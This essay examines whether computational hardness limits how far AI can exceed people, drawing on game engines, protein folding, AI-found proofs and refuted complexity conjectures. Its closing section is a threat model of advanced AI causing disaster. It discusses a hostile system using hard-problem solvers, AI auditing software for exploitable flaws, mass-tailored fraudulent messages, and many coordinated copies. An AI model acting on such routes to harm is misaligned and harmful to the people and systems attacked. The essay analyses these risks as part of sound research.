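Programs have surpassed people at both games without such a table. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so its advantage came from choosing better moves to examine.

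Superhuman play can still be flawed. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program learned to build a ring of stones that KataGo misjudged, and it won more than 97% of their games, even though human amateurs could beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat a top program in 14 games out of 15. Here too, average-case and worst-case performance were far apart, since a program that could beat any person who played normally lost to opponents who had found the right kind of position.

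### Predicting the shapes of proteins

Gwern quotes Naam's comment that "some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult". A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that trying every shape would be hopeless. If each of the 99 links in a chain of 100 amino acids had just three possible positions, there would be more than 10⁴⁷ shapes. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in a much simplified model, where the chain sits on a cubic grid.

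In 2020 DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a regular competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's error was nearly three times as large. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

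AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, and it compares a protein with its relatives in other species instead of searching through 10⁴⁷ shapes. For example, if two distant parts of the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. Natural proteins are also far from the worst case, because evolution favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably. Berger and Leighton's theorem covers any chain, including ones that would never settle into a stable shape.

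But Naam was partly right. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final structure without simulating how it folds. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and some proteins have no fixed shape to predict. Exact simulation, Naam's main example, is still infeasible for most molecules. But much of what biologists wanted from such a simulation was a good estimate of the structure, and getting that estimate didn't require exact simulation.

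### People against perfect play

To measure how far people fall short of the best possible performance, we need to know what that performance is, or at least have a much stronger player to compare them with, and chess provides both.

Researchers have built complete tables of perfect play for chess positions with at most seven pieces. A program starts with every possible checkmate, finds the positions from which a player can checkmate on the next move, and works backwards until it has covered every position. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson used an early table to defend a king and rook against a king and queen. Experts considered this an easy win for the queen, and from the chosen position perfect play would have won the rook within 31 moves. The grandmaster Walter Browne, a US champion, bet that he could do it within 50, the limit under the rules, and failed. After studying the endgame he tried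 again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan later compared very large numbers of human moves with such tables. They found that a position's difficulty predicts mistakes better than the player's skill or the time available. In some positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones.

For full games, researchers have to use engines as the standard. In a 2013 book quoted by Gwern, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that grandmasters, except at their very best, are lucky to match the chess engine Rybka's recommendations 55% of the time. The other 45% of moves aren't necessarily mistakes, since several moves may be equally good and Rybka was itself imperfect. A better measure is how much a move reduces a player's chance of winning. Gwern cites a 2021 estimate that professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of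 winning probability per move on average.

People also improved once they could learn from a stronger player. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. By their measure, the quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victories, and players tried new moves more often. Some of the gain may come from memorising an engine's openings. Even so, thousands of professionals with strong incentives to improve had stayed below a level that people could reach, and they probably thought they were much closer to perfect play than they were.

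### A short proof that people missed

Mathematics is a better guide to open-ended intellectual work than games are, because games have fixed rules and a clear winner. Mathematics has no table of perfect play to compare results against, but a short proof of an old problem shows that people had missed something within reach.

One such problem concerned Landau–Siegel zeros. For certain whole numbers q, mathematicians label each prime number p with χ(p), which is 1, −1 or, if p divides q, 0. The label depends only on the remainder when p is divided by q. From these labels they build a function L(s, χ), whose zeros contain information about how primes are distributed among the possible remainders. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a zero β just below 1. The conjecture was that none exists, or more precisely that there is a constant c > 0 such that

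(1 − β) log q ≥ c

for every q and every real zero β between 0 and 1. Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, calls this one of the central problems of analytic number theory. Carl Ludwig Siegel proved a weaker bound in 1935, but his method gives no way to calculate the constant in it. There have been many failed attempts to exclude the zeros, as Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, mentions.

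OpenAI's proof, dated 1 October 2026, was nine pages long. In outline, it works like this:

1. If some β were too close to 1, most primes up to a certain size would have the label −1.
2. From powers of carefully chosen numbers, one can construct a square table whose determinant leads to a whole number that isn't zero.
3. Each prime with the label −1 divides this whole number many times, so the number must be enormous.
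4. A direct estimate of its size shows that it isn't that large, which is a contradiction.

According to Banks, this type of method is familiar from another part of number theory, and the only fact it needs about L(s, χ) is a classical inequality. Banks checked the argument line by line and wrote a 19-page version that gives c an explicit value of 0.003.

Others soon simplified it. Kerr (2026), in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*, replaced the determinant with a counting argument and a theorem from 1981. Kerr's version is six pages long and a later one by Ben Green of Oxford is five, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* (2026). Guo (2026), in *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros*, used only integer and polynomial arithmetic and ordinary real calculus, and raised the constant to 0.01. Banks used Claude to draft the longer version,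 and Kerr acknowledges help from ChatGPT.

The Chinese report also quotes the mathematician Abhishek Saha, who asked why people had missed the proof for decades if five pages are enough. One answer is that a short proof can be very hard to find, because the number of possible five-page arguments is astronomical and the right combination of ideas looks natural only afterwards. This is consistent with P ≠ NP, since the proof was much easier to check than to find. But the search was just as hard for the AI, which succeeded where the experts had failed, so there was substantial room to improve on human performance, at least on this problem.

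OpenAI also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that implies an even stronger bound on β. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it instead connected old ones in ways nobody had noticed. By contrast, the mathematician who found the November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude calls the argument "incredibly long at the moment" on alpo.ge, though he expects others to simplify it greatly.

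We shouldn't judge OpenAI's system by its successes alone, since it solved under 10% of the about 4,000 open problems it was given (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). Most of the rest may be too hard for the system or have no short proof. But people had already failed to solve these problems, so the success rate is evidence of a large gap between the system and people in some areas of mathematics, though it is little evidence about the others.

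### Why people are unlikely to be near the maximum

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave an evolutionary reason to expect room for improvement on human abilities in general. He suggested that people are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Our ancestors' abilities rose gradually, but once they were just high enough for farming, writing and science, culture began to change far faster than genes could. We therefore built a civilisation soon after reaching the minimum intelligence required for one, and we are probably still near that minimum.

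This argument is good evidence that we are not at the maximum level of intelligence, but it doesn't show how far above us the maximum is. Even if intelligence beyond our level were extremely difficult to reach, the first species to build a civilisation would still be close to the minimum needed to build one. Biology gives some reasons to think that intelligence can go higher than ours. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on about 20 watts and send signals along nerves at no more than about 120 metres per second, while a data centre has none of these restrictions.

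### What a lead is worth

The ceiling argument also depends on small advantages having small effects, but in competition their effects are often large. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second, and Gwern notes that a shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a lot by removing the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes.

Gwern's main example uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

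1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the engine Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. The 476-point difference gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1.19)), or about 0.94, per game against Carlsen at his peak, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0.

Gwern reads this as a 94% chance of winning each game and calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. But an expected score counts each draw as half a win, so Komodo could score 0.94 on average while winning fewer than 94% of its games. Assuming the games are independent, the following combinations all give the same expected score.

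| Wins | Draws | Losses | Expected score per game | Chance of winning a five-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0% | 6% | 0.94 | 99.8% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.94 | 99.9% |
| 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.94 | 99.998% |

In these examples, draws make an upset in the match less likely, because they replace losses as well as wins. Gwern's conclusion therefore still holds after the correction. The rating difference is less certain, because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines and so aren't on quite the same scale as human ratings.

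Repetition matters even more when the lead is small. A 70-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.60. If no games are drawn, the stronger player wins a five-game match 68% of the time and a 101-game match about 98% of the time. A company or an army that makes slightly better decisions than its rival might also pull far ahead over hundreds of decisions.

This effect depends on the contests being fairly independent and on their results adding up. Neither is guaranteed outside a tournament. A rival may copy whatever works, or one early defeat may end the competition. A weaker player who finds a flaw that nearly always works, as Pelrine did, can become the likely winner.

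### Where there is little left to gain

On some tasks, people already do about as well as anyone could. In noughts and crosses, most adults can learn never to lose, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. Cook and Helsgaun's tours show that people with good software can also leave very little room for improvement on an NP-hard problem, and even a superintelligence couldn't beat a route that is provably the shortest.

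Marion Tinsley, the best draughts player in history, lost only seven games in a career of about 45 years, two of them to a computer program called Chinook. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so Tinsley had come remarkably close to the best possible result. The best human chess players turned out to be far from perfect play, even though both games are EXPTIME-complete on an n-by-n board, provided chess has no limit on the length of games.

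## How conjectures about hardness have fared

Most hardness results that bear on the ceiling argument are conditional, so they are only as reliable as the conjectures they depend on. Theorists have made such conjectures since the 1950s, and AI systems settled several of the best-known ones in the autumn of 2026.

### Kolmogorov's guess

In the 1950s the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires on the order of n² steps, as the method taught at school does. He thought that people, who had been multiplying for thousands of years, would have found a faster method if one existed. He presented the conjecture at a seminar in Moscow in 1960, and about a week later a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, had found a faster method.

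To multiply 47 by 63, the school method multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which takes four multiplications. Karatsuba's method takes three:

1. Multiply the tens digits: 4 × 6 = 24.
2. Multiply the units digits: 7 × 3 = 21.
3. Add the digits of each number and multiply the sums: (4 + 7) × (6 + 3) = 99.
4. Subtract the first two products from the third: 99 − 24 − 21 = 54. This equals 4 × 3 + 7 × 6, the part of the answer that counts tens.
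5. Put the parts together: 24 × 100 + 54 × 10 + 21 = 2,961.

For two-digit numbers, the extra additions cancel out the gain. But the trick also works on longer numbers if we cut each one in half and treat the halves as digits, and we can then multiply the halves the same way. With 1,024-digit numbers, ten rounds of halving replace about a million one-digit multiplications (4¹⁰) with roughly 59,000 (3¹⁰). The number of steps for n-digit numbers grows as n to the power log₂ 3, or about n¹·⁵⁸⁵. Software that multiplies very long numbers still uses the method.

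In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar trick for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual way of multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. Strassen was trying to prove that all eight were necessary when he found a way to use only seven. Applying his method to larger matrices, by repeatedly splitting them into blocks half as wide and half as tall, lowers the number of steps for n-by-n matrices from about n³ to about n²·⁸¹.

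The theorist William Gasarch lists the later records on the blog Computational Complexity. The exponent fell to 2.376 by 1990 and then barely moved, reaching 2.3712 in August 2026. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 that October, and in November the company proved that 2.25 is the limit for arithmetic circuits. Many theorists had expected the exponent to fall to 2, so they had been too optimistic about this problem.

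### Records broken by a hair

The other algorithmic records of October 2026 were much less dramatic. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps, which many theorists believed was the best possible. OpenAI's new algorithm takes about n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is 2⁻⁸². According to Computational Complexity, open-source contributors have since raised κ to about 2⁻¹⁴·³⁸, or 1/21,000. Even with this larger κ, the algorithm saves about 0.02% of the steps for trillion-bit numbers, ignoring constant factors.

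OpenAI also found an algorithm faster than n log n for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Aaronson (2026, *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*) did not expect anyone to use the algorithm in practice soon, and knew of no direct practical implications of any result in OpenAI's October release. He expected mathematicians to find uses for some of the ideas once they understood them.

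A day before that release, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams posted algorithms that refuted two older conjectures, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Theorists believed that no method could improve on n² steps by even a small power of n, but the new algorithm takes n¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps. The other concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, where the exponent of n fell from 3 to 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the new 3SUM algorithm to take half as many steps as the old one.

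### The exponential time hypothesis

The most important conjecture disproved that month was the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT instance with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps.

Researchers had been improving on the 2ⁿ steps of exhaustive search for decades. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions a 1985 method that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, and later methods took about 1.3ⁿ. Since 2^(εn) equals (2^ε)ⁿ, the hypothesis meant that the base can't get arbitrarily close to 1. If ε were 0.1, no method could have a base below about 1.07.

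This is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP. A method that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis but would not prove that P = NP, because 2^√n still grows faster than any polynomial.

Hundreds and perhaps thousands of published lower bounds relied on the hypothesis, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). The reduction from 3-SAT to cliques is a typical example. It turns an instance with m conditions into a network of 3m points, and a technique called sparsification lets theorists assume that m is at most a constant multiple of n. An algorithm that could find the largest clique among N points in 2^(εN) steps for every ε > 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT equally fast. So if the hypothesis was true, finding the largest clique took exponential time too. Theorists drew similar conclusions about vertex cover and about colouring a network with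 three colours.

Researchers also used a stronger version, the strong exponential time hypothesis, which states that if conditions can have enough terms, no method is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ settings of the n variables. The hypothesis implies limits even on easy problems. For example, it implies that finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of N takes about N² steps.

### How the refutation works

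On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic released a proof of its own soon afterwards. Both companies' algorithms solve 3-SAT in

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for every ε > 0. But it shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, the fraction is about 0.71 when n is a million and still 0.38 when n is 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The O also hides a constant that multiplies it.

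OpenAI's paper contains two methods. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the one in its main text, which counts the solutions of an instance. After some preparation that leaves each variable in only a few conditions, it works roughly as follows:

1. Write each condition as a formula that equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For "B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula is 1 − (1 − B)(1 − C). Multiplying the formulas for all the conditions gives 1 for a solution and 0 for any other setting, so adding up the products over all settings gives the number of solutions.
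2. Introduce a dial, T. In some conditions, replace a variable such as B with a blend of variables, such as (1 − T)B + TC. When T = 0, this is just B, so the total is still the number of solutions. As T changes, the total changes as a polynomial in T.
3. Choose the blends so that at certain other values of T, the variables fall into groups that are nearly independent. The algorithm can then count within each group and multiply the results. With 100 variables in two separate groups of 50, it has to try 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Where links between groups remain, the conditions use only summaries of the other groups, such as how many of their variables are true, and the algorithm goes through every combination of summaries.
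4. Use the totals at those values of T, together with their slopes and higher rates of change, to reconstruct the polynomial. Its value at T = 0 is the number of solutions.

Dias and Lima illustrate this with three variables and two conditions, "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight settings satisfy both. If we replace B in the second condition with (1 − T)B + TC, the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second condition involves only C, so the conditions no longer share a variable and we can multiply their solution counts, 3 × 1 = 3. Because the total is a straight line in T with slope −2, a value of 3 at T = 1 means the original count, at T = 0, is 5.

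In a large instance, smaller groups need more summaries, and the rates of change take a long time to compute. The proof is difficult mostly because it must keep all these computational demands low at once. Shiva Kintali soon wrote a simplified proof, which gives a separate algorithm for each ε with a running time of about 2^(εn).

Anthropic's algorithm instead divides the instance into K groups, where any two groups share some bits that must agree (Majdoddin 2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*). It arranges the groups in a square grid and rewrites the agreement checks as a sum of many simpler terms. For each term, it merges either the rows or the columns, whichever takes less computation, then repeats the procedure on the smaller set of merged groups.

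Each extra round divides the exponent of the running time by about √2 but roughly squares the number of groups needed. To make the exponent ten times smaller, the algorithm therefore needs about the hundredth power of the original number of groups.

### How large an instance would have to be

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an instance must be before OpenAI's two algorithms do anything other than exhaustive search. The faster one only does exhaustive search on every instance with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a number with 39,457 digits. The method outlined above only does exhaustive search on every instance with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

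An algorithm that avoids exhaustive search isn't necessarily faster. The following table shows how large an instance must be before the proofs guarantee a speedup. According to Majdoddin, the figure for five conditions per variable also comes from Szeider, and the figure for one condition per variable comes from Anthropic's paper. Dias and Lima calculated the figure for OpenAI's faster algorithm.

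| Algorithm | Conditions per variable | Size needed to beat exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ conditions |
| Anthropic | 5 | 2²⁷⁵⁶¹⁶ conditions |
| OpenAI | any fixed number | more than 2^(10⁹) variables and conditions |

Existing 3-SAT methods are already much faster than exhaustive search, so the new algorithms need still larger instances to beat them. Majdoddin used Claude to find improvements to Anthropic's algorithm. With one condition per variable, these lowered the size at which it overtakes the best older methods from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to 2⁴²⁰, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT, the estimated size is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also showed that no algorithm that merges groups on grids in this way can give a gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

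This is a problem for both sides of the debate about the ceiling argument. A central belief about hardness was false, and experts had missed this for 27 years. Yet nobody can solve any practical instance faster as a result. Someone who doubted AI's abilities because they believed 3-SAT takes exponential time was wrong about the mathematics, but large hard instances do remain out of reach of these methods.

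### What fell with the hypothesis

Now that the hypothesis has been refuted, the lower bounds that theorists derived from it are unproven. Some could still be true, because a false assumption can have true consequences, but others have turned out to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* notes that vertex cover and the problem of finding large sets of unconnected points now have algorithms that take less than exponential time.

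A similar reversal happened with cluster editing, the problem of adding or removing as few lines as possible so that a network splits into separate cliques. Cao and Chen conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time that grows slower than exponentially with the number of changes. Other researchers refuted the conjecture, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) confirms the conjecture by giving such an algorithm.

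In the 1930s Karl Menger asked whether the travelling salesman problem could be solved faster than by trying every round trip, which takes about n! steps for n cities. In the 1960s Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, found a method that takes about 2ⁿ × n² steps. According to *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”* (2026), this is still essentially the fastest method known for the worst case.

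A faster method for 3-SAT does not necessarily speed up every NP-complete problem, even though they all reduce to it, because a reduction can add variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. The natural way to express connectedness in 3-SAT takes about n log n variables for a network of n points. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time is roughly n√(log n) × log log n. This is larger than n, so trying all 2ⁿ sets of points would be faster.

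Theorists already have a weaker hypothesis to replace the one that failed. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the satisfiability hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues prove equivalent to the claim that, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) steps. The new algorithms don't contradict this claim, because their exponent is still larger than n^0.99 when n is large enough.

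Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. The change makes little difference to practical limits. If n is 1,000, then n⁰·⁹⁹ is about 933, and 2⁹³³ steps are as infeasible as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. However, theorists chose this replacement to be consistent with the algorithms they already knew, so that consistency is no evidence for it. Brunner and colleagues also discuss weaker hypotheses to use if this one fails too.

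Some evidence suggests that the new methods can't be improved much further. Dias and Lima prove that one form of OpenAI's method needs at least 2^(c√n) steps on random 3-SAT instances, for some constant c > 0. This grows much faster than any polynomial, but the proof doesn't cover the method's two sharper versions, and someone may find a different approach.

### A proved limit

AI systems have also proved that some problems are hard. The most important example concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is defined much like the determinant. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n matrix, both combine the same n! products, one for each way of choosing one entry from each row without using any column twice. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them.

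Because of those signs, adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged. The elimination method taught at school uses this property to compute the determinant in about n³ steps. The permanent lacks this property, and every known general method for computing it takes about 2ⁿ steps.

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications. This is the main case of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Anthropic published a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI published another later the same day. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports, Anthropic proved that such a circuit needs at least

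2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

operations for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Anthropic's bound equals n to the power c(log n)^(1/3). The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds any polynomial, but the exponent grows slowly. If c is 1 and the matrix has a million rows, log₂ n is about 20 and its cube root is about 2.7, so the theorem guarantees only that the permanent takes at least n²·⁷ operations. That is fewer than elimination takes to compute the determinant. Like the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, this theorem is a major result that has little bearing on instances of practical size.

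It also doesn't bring a proof of P ≠ NP as close as the name suggests. Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity that arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers. For example, we can usually tell whether an arithmetic circuit ever outputs a nonzero value by trying random inputs. The corresponding question about circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates is NP-complete.

### Which conjectures to trust

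Most of the conjectures that failed had named a precise rate of growth, such as n² for 3SUM or an exponent proportional to n for 3-SAT. Valiant's conjecture and the Unique Games Conjecture drew a coarser line between easy and hard, and both turned out to be true. P ≠ NP is also a coarse claim, since a faster algorithm would refute it only if it ran in polynomial time.

The pattern is suggestive, but there are few cases, and the recent ones come from the same two companies. We would also expect false conjectures to be settled before true ones, because refuting a limit takes only one algorithm, while proving it requires ruling out every possible algorithm.

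Gasarch gives another reason to treat P ≠ NP differently in old notes he published on Computational Complexity after the refutations. Two years earlier he had believed the conjectures about 3SUM, shortest paths and 3-SAT, largely because many people had failed to find faster algorithms. The evidence for P ≠ NP includes similar failures, but also that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Gasarch had wished for an equally strong reason to believe the other conjectures. About 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, compared with tens of thousands of NP-complete problems.

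Gasarch also suggested that a tidy formula is more likely than an ugly one to be the final answer. The exponent 2.25 for matrices is tidy, and it proved to be optimal for arithmetic circuits. But researchers have improved on two equally tidy results: n log n for multiplying whole numbers and the ratio 3/2 for the metric travelling salesman problem.

Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, 95% afterwards and 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The first change raised the probability he gave to P = NP by two-thirds, from 3% to 5%. These figures are one expert's judgements and were not calculated from a model.

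Experts disagree more about whether a proof is near. In June 2026, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he doubted he would live to see one. He argued that the only known way to reason about polynomial-time algorithms in general is to simulate them, and that theorists have shown simulation alone can't settle the question. He suggested first trying to prove something far simpler, such as that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems in n² steps, and predicted that that attempt would fail too.

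One reader objected that Alan Turing also had to rule out infinitely many programs, yet found a short proof that none of them solves the halting problem. Another replied that it is easier to show that no program ever succeeds than to show that none succeeds within a polynomial number of steps.

Part of Fortnow's case has weakened since June. He had stressed the gap between the problems AI was then solving and the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that include P versus NP. AI has since proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that nobody had yet retracted an AI result that came with a Lean proof, though several without one had not held up.

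In October Aaronson noted that P ≠ NP was missing from OpenAI's results, "surely not for lack of trying", but by late November he thought a proof might come within days or take more than a year. The problem was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow repeated his prediction.

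## What hardness says about danger from advanced AI

A proof that P ≠ NP should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger from advanced AI. The same goes for most of the theorems behind the ceiling argument, because they hold whether AI turns out to be dangerous or harmless.

### Weighing a theorem as evidence

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. Let D be the claim that advanced AI will cause a disaster, and let E be a piece of evidence. The ratio is

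P(E | D) / P(E | not D),

the probability of E if D is true divided by the probability of E if D is false. To update an estimate, we multiply the odds of D by this ratio. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 20% gives it odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

A theorem is true whatever happens with AI, so the two probabilities here describe how strongly we would have expected it before anyone proved it. We would have expected Håstad's theorem on the limits of approximating MAX-3SAT equally in a future with an AI disaster and in one without, so its ratio is 1.

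P ≠ NP is slightly more relevant, since a practical method for all NP problems might help a hostile system. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a disaster is 20% if P ≠ NP and 30% if P = NP. With Aaronson's 96% confidence in P ≠ NP, the overall estimate is

0.96 × 20% + 0.04 × 30% = 20.4%.

A proof of P ≠ NP would lower the estimated probability of disaster from advanced AI to 20%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.98. Even someone certain that P = NP would bring disaster would lower their estimate only from 23.2% to 20%. The effect is small partly because most experts already expect P ≠ NP.

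A specific bound on a specific task can matter far more. Suppose a spy agency has recorded an encrypted message and can't get at the sender or the recipient, so it must break the code to read it. Someone estimates a 20% chance that an AI will break the code within ten years. Cryptographers then show that breaking it takes at least 2¹²⁰ operations at the key size the sender used. Even if a chip could do each operation in a single step, the work would take about three million one-gigawatt data centres the full ten years.

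We might have given the cryptographers a 90% chance of finding such a bound if the message is safe, and a 2% chance if an AI is going to read it, since their analysis could contain a mistake. The ratio is then 0.02/0.9, or 1/45, and the estimate falls from 20% to about 0.6%.

If the agency could also steal the key from the recipient's laptop, the code could be strong even in a future where the agency reads the message, so we might raise the 2% to 60%. The ratio becomes 2/3 and the estimate falls only to 14%, so the same bound is much weaker evidence when the attacker has another way to read the message.

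### Which routes to harm need a hard problem solved?

No program can find every flaw in every other program, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. But an attacker needs only one flaw in software that people use, and anyone who suspects a flaw can usually check by trying the attack.

In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but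 SC Media UK reported no mass attacks.

Nobody had to solve an NP-hard problem exactly to find those flaws, or to work out whether PHP contained any others. PHP was not unusual. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page that collects AI news, AI models from Google and Anthropic found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, code that starts up many computers. The flaw let attackers bypass a protection called Secure Boot. In both cases the people who found the flaws reported them so that others could fix them. Defenders can use the same tools, but their task is harder in theory because they want to know that no flaws remain.

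Persuasion doesn't require a perfect solution either. Suppose that a fraudulent message, written to suit its reader, fools one employee in 100. If a company has 500 employees and their reactions are independent, the chance that at least one falls for it is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A fraudster who had to fool one particular, well-trained employee would succeed only 1% of the time. So the difficulty depends on how much choice the attacker has, which complexity theory doesn't measure.

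Being able to choose among problems also matters in research. OpenAI's success rate of under 10% on open mathematical problems would be discouraging for someone who needed one particular answer, but excellent for someone who could use any of several hundred. Someone trying to develop a weapon often has this flexibility, because they can pursue whichever design looks most promising and stop when one is harmful enough. They would still have to run experiments, which can take months and require equipment and materials that governments can control. Those obstacles may well prevent a disaster, but they are unrelated to NP-hardness.

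Running many copies of a system is computationally easy, since a thousand copies need only a thousand times the hardware of one. Gwern imagines software copies of human brains that are no better than people at any hard problem. Billions of them would still transform society. A human Go champion is selected from millions of children and takes at least 15 years to train, whereas a company can copy a Go program to another computer as soon as the program is trained.

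Coordinating the copies perfectly would be hard. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved, without relying on any conjecture, that no polynomial-time method can find the best joint plan for even two agents who see different parts of a situation. But human armies and companies face the same problem and still coordinate well enough to do great harm.

None of this shows that an AI would want to cause harm or would get away with it. Some plans would also require predicting events further ahead than people or machines can. For most of these routes, though, hardness theorems give us little reason to lower our estimates of the danger.

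### Encryption needs problems that are hard on average

An attacker who wants to read an encrypted message needs to solve a particular instance of the problem exactly. With AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit out of 128 produces gibberish.

RSA, a method from the 1970s, shows how a code can depend on a hard problem. In a toy version, the recipient picks two secret primes, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, along with the number 3. To send the message 2, the sender raises it to the power 3 and sends the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 8. The recipient knows that 55 = 5 × 11, so they can calculate (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. The private key is a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 40. The number 27 works, because 3 × 27 = 81. The recipient raises 8 to the power 27 and divides by 55, which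 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Anyone who can factor 55 can do the same, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

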